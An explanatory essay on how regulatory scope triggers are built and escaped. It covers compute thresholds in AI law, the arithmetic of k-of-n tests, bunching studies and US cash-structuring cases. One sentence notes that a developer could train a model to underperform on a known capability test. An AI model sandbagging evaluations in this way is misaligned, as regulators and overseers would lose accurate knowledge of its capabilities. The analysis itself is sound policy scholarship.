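# Scope triggers in AI rules: single-metric, combined and k-of-n tests, and how firms structure around them

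## What a scope trigger is made of

A scope trigger is the test that decides whether a rule applies to a given firm, model, product or transaction. Nearly every field of regulation uses them. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers employers with 15 or more employees. The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. AI got its first such numerical threshold in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (since revoked) set reporting duties for models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation.

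Any trigger leaves somebody just outside it, and a firm close to the boundary can often move itself, a deal or a product to the other side. How easily it can do that depends on how the drafters wrote the trigger.

### Why rules have thresholds

Complying with a rule costs money even for a firm that hardly does the thing in question. Somebody has to read the rule, work out whether it applies, design a form and train the staff, and the bill is about the same whether the firm hires five people a year or five hundred. The good that the rule does, on the other hand, grows with the activity: a minimum wage achieves more in a firm of a thousand workers than in a firm of five. Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?*, a 2004 law article, put this into a formula. Let *FC* be the fixed cost of compliance, *a* the further cost per unit of size and *b* the benefit per unit of size. Covering a firm is worthwhile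 only if *b* × size exceeds *FC* + *a* × size, so the rule should exempt every firm for which

size < *FC* / (*b* − *a*).

With a fixed cost of $200,000, a cost of $1 per unit and a benefit of $5 per unit, the threshold is 50,000 units.

Bradford argues that this result holds even if costs and benefits don't rise in straight lines. Cost starts above zero and benefit starts at zero, so there is some size below which the rule costs more than it achieves. This was a reply to the law professor Richard Pierce, who had argued against exemptions on the ground that small firms cause more than their share of the harm. An exemption's own costs, however, can make it not worth having. Firms must find out whether they qualify, the agency must police the exemption as well as the rule, and some firms will spend money on getting under the line. If these costs total *T* per firm, the line drops to (*FC* −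 *T*) / (*b* − *a*). At *T* = $50,000 the example's cutoff falls to 37,500 units, and once *T* reaches $200,000 no exemption is worth having. The case for a high threshold is therefore weaker when the trigger is easy to game, though gaming is not pure waste. Kaplow (2019), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, models how exemptions draw harmful activity towards exempt firms, and finds that a firm's incentive to cut output to become exempt can be too weak as well as too strong.

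The evidence for fixed costs is decent but mixed. Bradford cites an estimate that American firms with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee on federal rules in 2000, 60 percent more than larger firms did. However, firms may overstate their spending when asked about it, and a 1986 study of pollution control by William Brock and David Evans found no substantial advantage of scale. Bradford suspects, as Brock and Evans did, that existing exemptions for small plants explain that result.

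Supervisors also have limited time. In 2017, two AI models had passed 10^23 training operations. More than 200 had done so by the time *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* appeared in a law journal, and an agency with a threshold at that level would have had to look at all of them.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observe in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that most risks vary continuously while thresholds set discrete boundaries, so two models on either side of a threshold may be nearly the same. Lawmakers can make the change in duties more gradual by adding tiers, with light duties at one size and heavier duties at another, but each tier then needs its own trigger.

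### The parts

Bommasani and colleagues use "threshold" for the whole decision rule of comparing a quantity with a value and giving more scrutiny to whatever lies above it. The term therefore covers several drafting choices, and a firm can exploit each of them separately.

The *object* is what the rule covers: a firm, a model, a product or a transaction. The *metric* is the quantity measured, and the *threshold* is the value it is compared with. A metric and its threshold make one *criterion*. The *measuring period* is the time over which the metric is measured. The *counting unit* is the set of entities or activities included in the total, and it can be larger than the object. For example, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the heavier duties in SB 53, California's frontier AI law, fall on developers that "together with affiliates" had revenue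 above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is an entity that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. Without those words, a developer could stay under the threshold by booking its sales in a sister company. The last part, the *logical form*, is how several criteria combine.

Small choices of wording in any of these parts can matter. The US Clean Air Act requires certain permits for plants that emit, or have the potential to emit, 100 tons of a pollutant a year, so a plant cannot avoid them merely by running below capacity for a year. If a rule uses the previous year's revenue, a company whose revenue multiplies between January and December stays outside it until the year is over.

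The metric is usually the hardest choice. Bommasani and colleagues sort the candidates for AI into properties of the developer, such as headcount; the model's costs; its capabilities; and its impact, such as the number of users. They advise starting from the purpose of the law. A rule meant to spare start-ups can use company size, and a rule against misuse can use the model's capabilities. Bradford similarly advises picking the dimension along which the rule's benefit grows, or a proxy that tracks it. For example, sales might stand in for pollution if sales follow output and output follows emissions.

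Three practical matters then weigh against the ideal metric: when the number becomes available, whether people agree on how to measure it, and who can check it. A developer can estimate a model's computation before training, but learns its capabilities afterwards and its number of users only after release. On checking, Bommasani and colleagues point to New York, where an earlier AI rule let each company decide for itself whether it was in scope, and widespread "null compliance" followed.

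### What training compute is

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A chip's speed, by contrast, is measured in operations per second. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion. There is no industry standard for measuring or reporting training compute. Most estimates include only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and leave out test runs and later fine-tuning on selected material. The EU AI Act counts more, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

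AI laws measure compute because it combines properties that other metrics have only individually. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists six. Compute correlates with capability, and so with risk. No developer can train without it. It is a number, the developer can estimate it in advance, and outsiders could verify it afterwards, for instance from the chip-hours that cloud companies bill. Large amounts are also so expensive that universities and small firms drop out of scope without a separate exemption. The correlation with capability is the weak point, because techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in compute would, and better algorithms reduce the compute a given capability requires. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder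 of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. Capability thresholds would follow the risk more closely, but testers disagree on methods, and a developer could train a model to underperform on a known test.

### How criteria combine

A single-metric trigger has one criterion. A firm or model meets an all-of trigger only by meeting every criterion, and an any-of trigger by meeting at least one. A k-of-n trigger requires at least *k* of its *n* criteria, whichever they are. The first three are special cases, with *k* = 1 for any-of, *k* = *n* for all-of and *n* = 1 for single-metric. Drafters also nest the forms, most often as "A and (B or C)".

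| Form | Rule applies when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-metric | the one criterion holds | Americans with Disabilities Act: the employer has 15 or more employees |
| All-of | every criterion holds | California's SB 53, heavier duties: the developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its group has revenue above $500 million |
| Any-of | at least one criterion holds | EU AI Act, Article 51: the model has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission decides that it is equivalent to one that has |
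| k-of-n | at least *k* of *n* criteria hold | European company accounts: a company outgrows the "small" class by exceeding two of three limits, on balance sheet, turnover and staff |
| A and (B or C) | A holds, and so does B or C | US merger notification: the deal exceeds a lower value line, and either exceeds a higher line or involves parties of a certain size |

Many statutes describe who is exempt rather than who is covered, and converting one description into the other swaps "and" with "or". In Bradford's antitrust example, a legislature could exempt price-fixing in any market with under $10,000 of sales, and separately exempt price-fixing by firms with less than 5 percent of a market. Because either exemption is enough, the rule covers firms only if both the market's sales and their share of it reach the limits, which is an all-of trigger. If the legislature instead writes one exemption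 that requires both a small market and a small share, the rule covers firms when *either* limit is reached. In general, an exemption for anyone below at least *k* of *n* limits amounts to a trigger that requires reaching at least *n* − *k* + 1 of them. A two-of-three exemption therefore becomes a two-of-three trigger.

### Structuring and the rules against it

Structuring means arranging transactions, products or entities to avoid meeting a trigger, whether or not the law forbids doing so. For example, a bank customer can split one deposit into two, and a developer can stop a training run early. Entity-splitting is a form of structuring in which the owners divide one business among several legal entities, each below the threshold.

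If firms' sizes would otherwise follow a smooth curve, an unusual number of firms just below a threshold and a gap just above it suggest that some of them structured themselves to stay under it. Economists call this bunching. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021) describes how researchers looked for bunching among US listed companies, whose disclosure duties depend on their public float (the value of the shares in outside investors' hands). The researchers reason that the more firms bunch to avoid a rule, the more it must cost them. The method needs many firms, so it is harder to apply to AI, which has only a few dozen large developers.

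Lawmakers commonly use aggregation rules and purpose tests to deter firms from structuring around a trigger. An aggregation rule counts related entities or transactions together, so that splitting them does not help. California's law does this with the words "together with affiliates", and the EU does something similar by adding fine-tuning compute to pre-training compute. A purpose test disregards an arrangement made to avoid the trigger. It covers methods of avoidance that the drafters did not foresee, but the authority has to show why the firm acted as it did.

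The third answer is designation, in which an authority decides that a particular firm or model is covered, whether or not it meets a numerical threshold. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model after considering a list of criteria, which begins with the number of parameters and the quality or size of the data set, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*. The list does not set a number *k* of criteria that a model must meet. A provider whose model passes the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue at the same time that the model should not be classed as having systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The EU threshold therefore creates a presumption that the provider can contest, whereas in many older regimes the number alone decides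 whether a firm is covered.

### Avoidance, evasion and misreporting

People use "getting round the rule" to mean three different things. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^26.

The developer might train a smaller model, using 0.9 × 10^26 operations. This is avoidance, because the model really is below the threshold and no rule forbids keeping it there. The legislature may even have hoped for this.

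It might instead run all 1.2 × 10^26 operations and report 0.9 × 10^26 in its filing. This is misreporting, since the model meets the trigger but the filing is false. The remedy is inspection or a metric that someone else can check, because better drafting of the threshold would not help.

Or it might have two subsidiaries do 0.6 × 10^26 each, on parts of what becomes one product. This involves no lying, and whether it works depends on the law. If the law counts each subsidiary's run alone, this is avoidance again. If the law has an aggregation rule or a purpose test, the developer has to comply as if it had never split the work. Some laws also punish the arrangement itself, which makes it evasion. In the US, for example, it is a crime to break up cash deposits to keep a bank from filing the report due above $10,000, even if every deposit is genuine and every record accurate. Tax lawyers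 often use "evasion" more loosely, for concealment as well, so it's worth checking which meaning is intended.

A firm that really shrank, a firm that split and a firm that understated its figures all appear in the same cluster just below the threshold, so bunching alone does not show which of these happened. Compute is harder still to check, because a developer can lower its total by choosing what to leave out. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that companies might find "creative ways" to account for compute, and mentions proposals to monitor usage below the threshold to detect structuring and outsourcing. Until a law defines what belongs in the count, a regulator may struggle to prove that a figure just under the threshold is false.

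## What it costs to escape each kind of trigger

How hard a trigger is to escape depends on its logical form as well as its numbers. The forms can be compared with arithmetic alone under three simplifying assumptions: firms report honestly, a firm can drop below one threshold without affecting the others, and the law applies to each company separately.

### Shedding criteria

Take a k-of-n trigger and a firm that meets *m* of the *n* criteria. The rule covers the firm as long as *m* is at least *k*. To get out, the firm has to bring its count down to *k* − 1, so it must shed

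*m* − (*k* − 1) = *m* − *k* + 1

criteria. Shedding a criterion means moving the metric to the other side of its threshold, and it costs the firm whatever it gives up by doing so, such as sales or a better product. The cheapest way out is to shed the *m* − *k* + 1 cheapest criteria.

Suppose a rule sets limits on staff, assets and revenue, and a firm is over all three. Getting under the staff limit would cost it $5 million a year, the asset limit $20 million and the revenue limit $40 million. Under an all-of-three trigger, the firm only has to get under the staff limit, for $5 million a year. Under a two-of-three trigger, it has to get under the staff and asset limits, for $25 million. Under an any-of-three trigger, it has to get under all three, for $65 million. Engineers count failures in machines the same way. The k-of-n system in *Reliability of Series and Parallel Systems with Correlated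 Nodes* (2016) runs as long as *k* of its *n* parts work, so it stops once *n* − *k* + 1 parts have failed.

Adding a criterion to an all-of trigger can therefore weaken it. If a fourth criterion costs only $2 million to shed, the cost of escape falls from $5 million to $2 million, but the cost of escaping an any-of trigger rises to $67 million. Chip designers exploited all-of tests in US export controls by changing only one specification. The advantage of two-of-three over all-of also shrinks for firms that meet only two criteria. A firm over the asset and revenue limits, but not the staff limit, needs to shed one criterion and pays $20 million.

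A firm facing a nested trigger looks for the cheapest change that takes it outside the rule. With "A and (B or C)", it either stops meeting A or stops meeting both B and C, whichever costs less. If one of the conditions is designation by an authority, as in the EU AI Act, the firm cannot simply stop meeting it, because the authority makes that decision.

A firm will pay these prices only if complying costs more. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this kind of choice as a game. A decision-maker publishes a rule for sorting people, and the people then change their features, at a cost, to get the result they want. For example, the number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, but if a school used it for admissions, parents could buy an attic full of unread books. In the model, acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so people change their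 features only if doing so costs less than 2. For a scope trigger, the gain from escaping is the compliance cost avoided. If the rule costs the firm in the example $15 million a year, the firm escapes the all-of trigger and complies under the other two. At $30 million, it also escapes the two-of-three trigger.

Hardt and colleagues propose choosing the rule with firms' reactions in mind. Suppose a legislature wants to cover firms above size 100, and every firm would give up to 10 units of size to be exempt. If the threshold is 100, firms up to size 110 shrink to escape the rule. If it is 90, firms between 90 and 100 shrink to escape, but firms above 100 stay covered because they would have to give up more than 10 units. The rule then covers exactly the right firms, though some have shrunk needlessly. This works only if the legislature knows the cost of shrinking and that cost is much the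 same for every firm. The other obvious defence is to keep the rule secret, which is impossible for a law, and Hardt and colleagues doubt that it works even for credit scores, since information leaks.

### Putting the criteria in different companies

A firm that sheds staff, assets or revenue to escape a trigger gives up part of its business. A group of companies may not have to, because it can employ the staff in one company, hold the assets in another and book the revenue in a third. The group stays the same size, but no single company meets all the criteria.

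A company is outside a k-of-n trigger when it meets at most *k* − 1 criteria. To spread *m* criteria over companies that hold *k* − 1 each, the group needs

⌈*m* / (*k* − 1)⌉

companies, where the brackets mean rounding up. For all-of-three that is 3/2, so two companies are enough. Two-of-three takes three companies. Under any-of, *k* − 1 is zero and no company may meet even one criterion, so no number of companies helps. The same goes for a single-metric trigger.

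Firms can also combine separation with shedding, which is often cheaper than either alone. Suppose each extra company costs $10 million a year to run. Under the all-of trigger, the cheapest plan is still to shed the staff criterion for $5 million. Under the two-of-three trigger, shedding alone costs $25 million, and full separation costs $20 million because it takes two extra companies. The firm pays only $15 million if it sheds the staff criterion for $5 million and puts assets in one company and revenue in another for $10 million more. An aggregation rule blocks this plan and raises the cost of escape back to $25 million. A firm that would pay $18 million to comply therefore escapes the two-of-three trigger if there is no aggregation rule, and complies if there is one.

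### Dividing the number itself

A firm may be able to escape a single-metric trigger by splitting the amount being measured, though it has no second metric to separate from the first. If each company or transaction may reach a limit *L* but not exceed it, a total of *q* must be split among at least ⌈*q*/*L*⌉ of them. Someone with $25,000 in cash needs three deposits if deposits above $10,000 are reported. A group with $1.2 billion of revenue needs three companies if the limit is $500 million each.

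If a group can divide every metric among separate companies, splitting up defeats any-of triggers too, and the metric furthest over its limit determines how many companies it needs. Suppose a group has assets at 3.5 times the limit, revenue at 2.2 times and staff at 1.4 times. If it splits into four equal companies, each is below every limit. The strength of an any-of trigger therefore depends on including at least one metric that the firm can't divide, or on an aggregation rule that counts the companies together. To escape a two-of-three trigger, the same group needs only two companies if it divides itself unevenly. One company takes assets of 2.6 times the limit and revenue of 0.9 times, the other takes assets of 0.9 times and revenue of 1.3 times, and each has half the staff. Each company exceeds exactly one limit.

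A firm can split its cash, revenue, assets or staff into parts that each fall below a threshold, and the parts still add up to the same whole. It can't split the training compute of one model this way, because two runs of half the size produce two weaker models. Developers can still lower the compute counted for a given model. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques for doing so, including reusing components of existing models.

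Splitting a group doesn't divide its ratios either. Leverage is a firm's assets divided by its equity (the owners' own money). A group's leverage is the average of its parts' leverage, weighted by their equity, so at least one part is always as leveraged as the whole. But if the trigger is an all-of test that combines leverage with size, the group can put much of its debt in a small company. Suppose the rule covers firms with assets above 50 and leverage above 15, and a group has assets of 100 and equity of 5, a leverage of 20. It could split into one company with assets of 55 and equity of 4.5, a leverage of about 12, and another with assets of 45 and equity of 0.5, a leverage of 90. The rule would cover neither company, but the split works only if someone is willing to lend to the second.

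Firms and people can also shift what goes into a ratio. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, found a clear case in Pakistani income tax records. Pakistan taxed people as self-employed if self-employment made up more than half of their income, and otherwise as wage earners, who paid substantially lower rates. More taxpayers than expected had a self-employment share just below 50 percent, and fewer than expected had one just above it, because some had moved income between the two categories.

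### Notches and exemptions

In their study of how many taxpayers fall on either side of a threshold, Kleven and Waseem distinguish a *notch*, where the whole bill jumps once the line is crossed, from a *kink*, where only the rate on further income rises. Most scope triggers are notches. Suppose a rule costs $200,000 a year once revenue exceeds $50 million, and a firm earns 10 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. The firm makes $5 million at $50 million of revenue, but only $4.9 million at $51 million, because the rule takes $200,000 from its $5.1 million profit. Its profit stays below $5 million until revenue reaches $52 million.

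Kleven and Waseem call such a range "strictly dominated" because no firm that understood the rule would choose to be in it, so without mistakes it would be empty. Some firms from further up would also join the bunch, since extra sales take effort and capital and may not be worth the bill. The more easily firms can adjust, the further up these firms come from.

In the tax records for 2006 to 2008, the self-employed bunched sharply below every notch, with a gap above, and wage earners did so more weakly. Yet about 90 percent of wage earners in the dominated ranges, and 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed there, did not react to the notch. The paper estimates that without such frictions, bunching would have been ten times as large among wage earners and two to five times as large among the self-employed. Taxpayers who had filed before were less likely to make the mistake of reporting income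 in a dominated range. A cluster below a threshold can therefore greatly understate how strongly firms would respond once they understood the rule. A large AI developer with its own lawyers is presumably closer to the experienced taxpayers.

In 2008 Pakistan let wage earners choose between the old tax schedule, which had notches, and one with kinks. Bunching at the old notches disappeared, and there was hardly any at the new kinks. This is evidence for phasing in duties above a threshold where possible, though some, such as publishing a safety plan, are all-or-nothing.

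Bunching also depends on how easily someone can change the metric. In Colombia, the estimated value of a public contract determines which purchasing procedure applies. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) counts 49,631 more procedures just below the threshold for small purchases than a smooth distribution would have. This excess is 86 percent of all procedures in the last five percent below the threshold. Of these, 12,561 sit exactly on the threshold, which the law allows. At the higher threshold, for full tenders, the corresponding share was 63 percent. An estimate is easy to adjust, so it makes a poor metric for a trigger.

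A threshold can still be good policy. *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985) shows that when compliance has economies of scale, lighter rules for small firms can leave some people better off and nobody worse off. But the regulator in its model taxes harmful output and, as Kaplow points out, can see how productive each firm is. A productive firm therefore gains nothing by making itself look small, which removes most of the difficulty.

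In Kaplow's model, the regulator observes only output, and firms above the exemption line must comply. The most productive firms produce well above the line and comply, those in the middle cluster exactly at it, and the least productive stay below. Some firms in the middle group would have produced more under the rule but cut their output to avoid it. This can be good or bad, because exempt output does more harm per unit but there is less of it. Suppose a firm would make 100 units under the rule, each doing harm of 1, and instead makes 60 exempt units. If each exempt unit does harm of 1.5, total harm falls from 100 to 90. If each does harm of 2, it rises to 120. The firm at the margin is indifferent between the two choices, so neither its profits nor its compliance costs affect the comparison. In one of Kaplow's cases, the largest firms all shrink to the line, so the rule does good even though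 no firm complies.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that trains a smaller model to stay below a compute threshold, but not to separation or to dividing a business among sister companies, where the activity continues at full size and the rule no longer covers it.

### Accuracy against escape

An any-of trigger looks best on escape costs, but it covers many firms that the legislature never meant to burden. A *false alarm* is a firm that the trigger covers but should exempt, and a *miss* is a firm that it exempts but should cover. Suppose each of three criteria has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm and a 20 percent chance of a miss, and the errors are independent. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives the formulas for combining three medical tests, which apply directly here.

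An any-of trigger misses a firm only if all three criteria do, with probability 0.2³ = 0.8 percent. It gives a false alarm if any criterion does, with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 percent. An all-of trigger misses a firm if any criterion does, and gives a false alarm only if all three do. A two-of-three trigger gives a false alarm if at least two criteria do, with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent. The last two columns of the table show the miss rates when every firm that ought to be covered escapes one or two criteria.

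| Trigger | False alarms | Misses | Misses after shedding one | Misses after shedding two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single criterion | 10% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Any-of-three | 27.1% | 0.8% | 4% | 20% |
| Two-of-three | 2.8% | 10.4% | 36% | 100% |
| All-of-three | 0.1% | 48.8% | 100% | 100% |

Among 1,000 firms of which 100 ought to be covered, the any-of trigger covers 99 of the 100 and 244 others. Two-of-three covers 90 and 25 others, and all-of covers 51 and one other. If no firm restructures to avoid the rule, two-of-three is the best of the three for most purposes, and it both misses fewer firms and wrongly covers fewer than a single criterion does. It works less well once firms start restructuring, because a firm that escapes one criterion is then covered only if it meets both of the others.

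A legislature can reduce the any-of trigger's false alarms by raising each threshold, though the trigger will then miss more firms. Suppose the three criteria are independent. If each gave a false alarm only 3.45 percent of the time, the combined rate would be back at 10 percent. Even if each then missed 40 percent of the firms it should cover, the three together would miss only 6.4 percent, so the legislature could set every threshold quite high.

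The criteria are seldom independent, because big companies tend to be big in staff, assets and revenue at once. If the criteria always agreed, every form of trigger would perform like a single criterion, with 10 percent false alarms and 20 percent misses. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*, show that when two tests' results are positively correlated, an either-positive rule gives fewer false alarms and more misses than it would if the tests were independent, and a both-positive rule does the opposite. Suppose the three criteria always agree for half of all firms and are independent for the other half. The any-of trigger then has 18.6 percent false alarms and 10.4 percent misses, two-of-three has 6.4 and 15.2, and all-of has about 5 and 34.4. All three are closer to the single criterion's rates than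 they would be under full independence. Böttcher and colleagues also use inequalities that hold however the tests are related. Applied here, these put the any-of trigger's false alarms between 10 and 30 percent and the all-of trigger's misses between 20 and 60 percent.

Extra criteria are useful only if they measure something new. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026), a survey of how sensor networks combine yes-or-no reports, uses the same family of counting rules. It treats several readings from one sensor as repeated decisions, not as additional sensors. Similarly, three limits that all follow company size are close to one limit counted three times. The survey also notes that the count needed must change when some reports are missing. This matters for AI because a model has no user numbers before release. If one criterion in a two-of-three trigger is still unknown, the trigger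 applies only when both of the others are met, unless the law provides otherwise.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Firms can lie about a metric instead of changing it. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add inspection to the kind of model that Hardt and colleagues built. The total cost of faking a feature is then the cost of the fake itself plus *p* × Δ, where *p* is the probability of detection and Δ is how much worse off the person is if caught than if not. In their example, earning a credential honestly costs an applicant 0.6, faking a statement of assets costs 0.2, and Δ is 2. The applicant lies when the chance of detection is 5 percent, because the fake then costs 0.3 in total, but earns the credential when the chance is 40 percent, because the fake then costs 1.0.

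In their model, the chance that an inspector catches at least one fake grows with the number of features a person fakes. If each false figure costs nothing to produce and has a 30 percent chance of detection, and Δ is $50 million, then one false figure has an expected cost of $15 million, two cost $25.5 million and three about $33 million. The firm with shedding costs of $5, $20 and $40 million still escapes the all-of trigger honestly for $5 million. To escape two-of-three, it sheds staff and lies about assets, for $20 million instead of $25 million. To escape any-of, it sheds staff and lies about the other two criteria, for $30.5 million instead of $65 million. Lying reduces the cost of escape most for the any-of trigger, because honest escape was so expensive. That trigger therefore needs the most inspection, but inspection alone would not restore the $65 million cost, since the expected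 cost of lying can never exceed Δ.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that welfare is highest when there is just enough inspection to deter faking, because inspectors sometimes accuse honest people. They also find that an enforcer who does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers heavy penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm prefers lighter penalties and more checks.

The problem is worst where a low reported figure also reduces the chance of a check. Spain's Large Taxpayers Unit monitors firms that report revenue above €6 million. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found in *Under the Radar* that firms bunch below that line to avoid stricter enforcement, more so in sectors where transactions leave more of a paper trail. Records from other parties help only if the authority compares them with the firm's own figures. A study published by the Cato Institute found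 that in 24 percent of company tax filings, the firm reported less revenue than third parties had.

Shedding costs also interact, so they don't simply add up as assumed. Selling one division may cut staff, assets and revenue together, so a firm that could do this for $45 million would not pay $65 million to escape the any-of trigger. The total can also exceed the sum of the separate costs when meeting one limit makes another harder to meet. For example, a bank that shrinks by paying out capital to its shareholders gets under a size limit but raises its leverage.

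*Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023) works out a case of this second kind, in which a candidate must pass two tests, just as a firm must get below every limit of an any-of trigger. Passing one test alone costs 0.2 and the other 1, but passing both at once costs √2, about 1.41, because progress on one undoes progress on the other. If the tests come in sequence, the candidate can pass the first and then the second without still meeting the first, for a total of 1.25. Taking tests in sequence never costs the candidate more than taking them together, and in some cases it costs far less. A law that measures staff numbers in June and assets in December lets firms do the same, which a single measuring date would prevent.

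Splitting a business could cost far more or far less than the $10 million per company in the earlier example. Two companies that depend on each other need contracts, separate accounts and often separate managers. Lenders may charge more when they can claim only one company's assets. A developer that trains its models in one company and sells them through another has to license the models from the first to the second. But a group that already has dozens of subsidiaries, set up for tax or liability reasons, may need only to reassign a contract, which costs almost nothing. For such a group, a two-of-three trigger without an aggregation rule is almost as easy to escape as an all-of trigger.

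## One number: cash reports and bank size lines

American law has two long-running examples of a trigger with one number. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer can stay below that figure by splitting the cash over an extra trip. Banks also take on heavier duties when their total assets pass certain lines, and the best studied are $10 billion and $50 billion. Those lines count the assets of the whole banking group, so a group can't avoid them by adding subsidiaries and has to stay smaller instead.

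### How the cash report works

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 let the Treasury require reports on cash transactions from banks and anyone else taking part, but the Treasury required them only from banks. A bank files a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash, and investigators use the reports to look for money laundering and tax evasion.

The obvious way to avoid a report is to split the cash into smaller transactions, but the daily aggregation rule, 31 CFR 1010.313, partly blocks this (*Aggregation*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the rule). A bank must count all its domestic branches as one. It must also treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. Deposits made at night, over a weekend or on a holiday count towards the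 next business day. The bank totals cash in and cash out separately, so a $6,000 deposit and a $6,000 withdrawal on the same day do not trigger a report.

Suppose someone has $25,000 in cash to pay in. The last column applies the offence of structuring, which Congress created in 1986.

| How the $25,000 arrives | Does a bank owe a report? | Is it a crime? |
|---|---|---|
| One deposit | Yes | No |
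| $8,500, $8,500 and $8,000 on one day, at three branches of one bank | Yes, if the bank knows they are for one person | Yes, if the aim is to avoid a report |
| The same three sums on Friday night, Saturday and Monday, at one bank | Yes, on the same condition, because all three count as Monday's | Yes, if the aim is to avoid a report |
| The same three sums on one day, at three different banks | No | Yes, if the aim is to avoid a report |
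| The same three sums on three business days, at one bank | No | Yes, if the aim is to avoid a report |
| $5,000 of a shop's takings on each of five business days | No | No |

Whether a bank must combine cash deposits depends on what it knows. In an example from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau in charge of the reports, a man pays $5,000 into his own account and, later the same day, $6,000 into his employer's. If the bank knows that he made both deposits, it must report $11,000. The question is harder when one person owns separate companies. FinCEN also ruled on a Mr. Smith, who owned three businesses and covered a shortfall in any of their accounts from the other two. The test was again whether the cash moved by or on behalf of one person, so a shared owner is not enough on its own to decide whether the bank must combine the companies' transactions.

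### Split deposits before 1986

For the first sixteen years, no statute mentioned splitting transactions. On 13 November 1980, a customer of the Haymarket Cooperative Bank in Massachusetts bought three cheques of $8,500 each, one at one branch and two from different tellers at another. Between 18 November and 1 December he bought nine more, for $75,000 in total. The bank filed no reports. Prosecutors said he had made two large transactions disguised as smaller ones, and a jury convicted him of concealing a material fact from the government and of violating the reporting law.

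In *United States v. Anzalone* (1985), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out Anzalone's conviction. The court reasoned that he had no fair warning, because only banks had a duty to report and neither the statute nor the regulations told customers not to split their cash. The court could point to government auditors, who had told Congress in 1981 that the rules did not specifically prohibit dividing a large transaction. The instruction to add up a customer's transactions in one day appeared only on the form that banks filled in.

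A concurring judge distinguished between the two sets of cheques. On 13 November the bank had a duty to report, and the customer may have been hiding this from it by using different tellers and branches. In the following weeks he never bought more than $10,000 in a single day, so he was keeping the duty from arising at all. The daily counting rule makes the same distinction.

Other appeals courts disagreed. The Justice Department's 1988 Supreme Court brief, *Carlos Lafaurie, Petitioner v. United States of America*, lists decisions from the Second, Fourth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits that held customers liable for causing a bank to miss a report, and decisions from the First, Seventh, Eighth and Ninth that did not. The Eleventh Circuit had upheld the conviction of a man who bought about 21 cheques, some in false names, for roughly $185,200 in cash. The First Circuit did hold a bank liable,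 in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), for not reporting a withdrawal of more than $10,000 that a customer made at one time with several smaller cheques.

Congress settled the question in the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986, which was meant, according to the committee reports, to overrule *Anzalone*. Section 5324 of title 31 made it an offence to structure a transaction "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements", even if no bank had to file a report. The Senate committee's example was a person who turns $18,000 into two $9,000 cheques at two banks, or on two days. The reporting threshold stayed at $10,000, but the purpose test now covered people who split transactions to stay under it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. According to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, it rises to ten if the person breaks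 another law at the same time or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

### Ratzlaf and Congress's reply

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino, and a week later he came back with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it would have to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could take a cashier's cheque instead. It lent him a limousine and sent an employee with him to local banks, where he and his wife bought cheques for $9,500 each. When some banks told them that buying one cheque each would trigger a report, they cancelled and went elsewhere. He paid off $76,000 of the debt that day.

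The daily rule worked at each bank Ratzlaf tried to use twice, but it had no effect on his combined transactions across banks. He admitted that he knew about the reports and meant to avoid them, but said in his defence that he did not know avoiding them was a crime. The Supreme Court accepted this defence by five votes to four in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994).

The majority argued mainly from the statute's wording. The penalty clause punished only a person "willfully violating" the law, and section 5324 already required a purpose of evading reports, so "willfully" had to add something. Justice Ginsburg also denied that splitting is so obviously wrong that anyone would know it is illegal. She gave the examples of a shopkeeper who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week because she fears a tax audit, and people who split their cash because they fear burglars or want to hide money from a former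 spouse. She recalled an 1862 stamp duty on cheques of $20 or more. The Court had said in 1873 that a man who avoided the duty by writing two $10 cheques had every right to do so.

Justice Blackmun answered for the dissenters that ignorance of the law is no excuse, and that a person who structures cash transactions knows by definition that the law regulates them. Nine other circuits had read the statute the same way.

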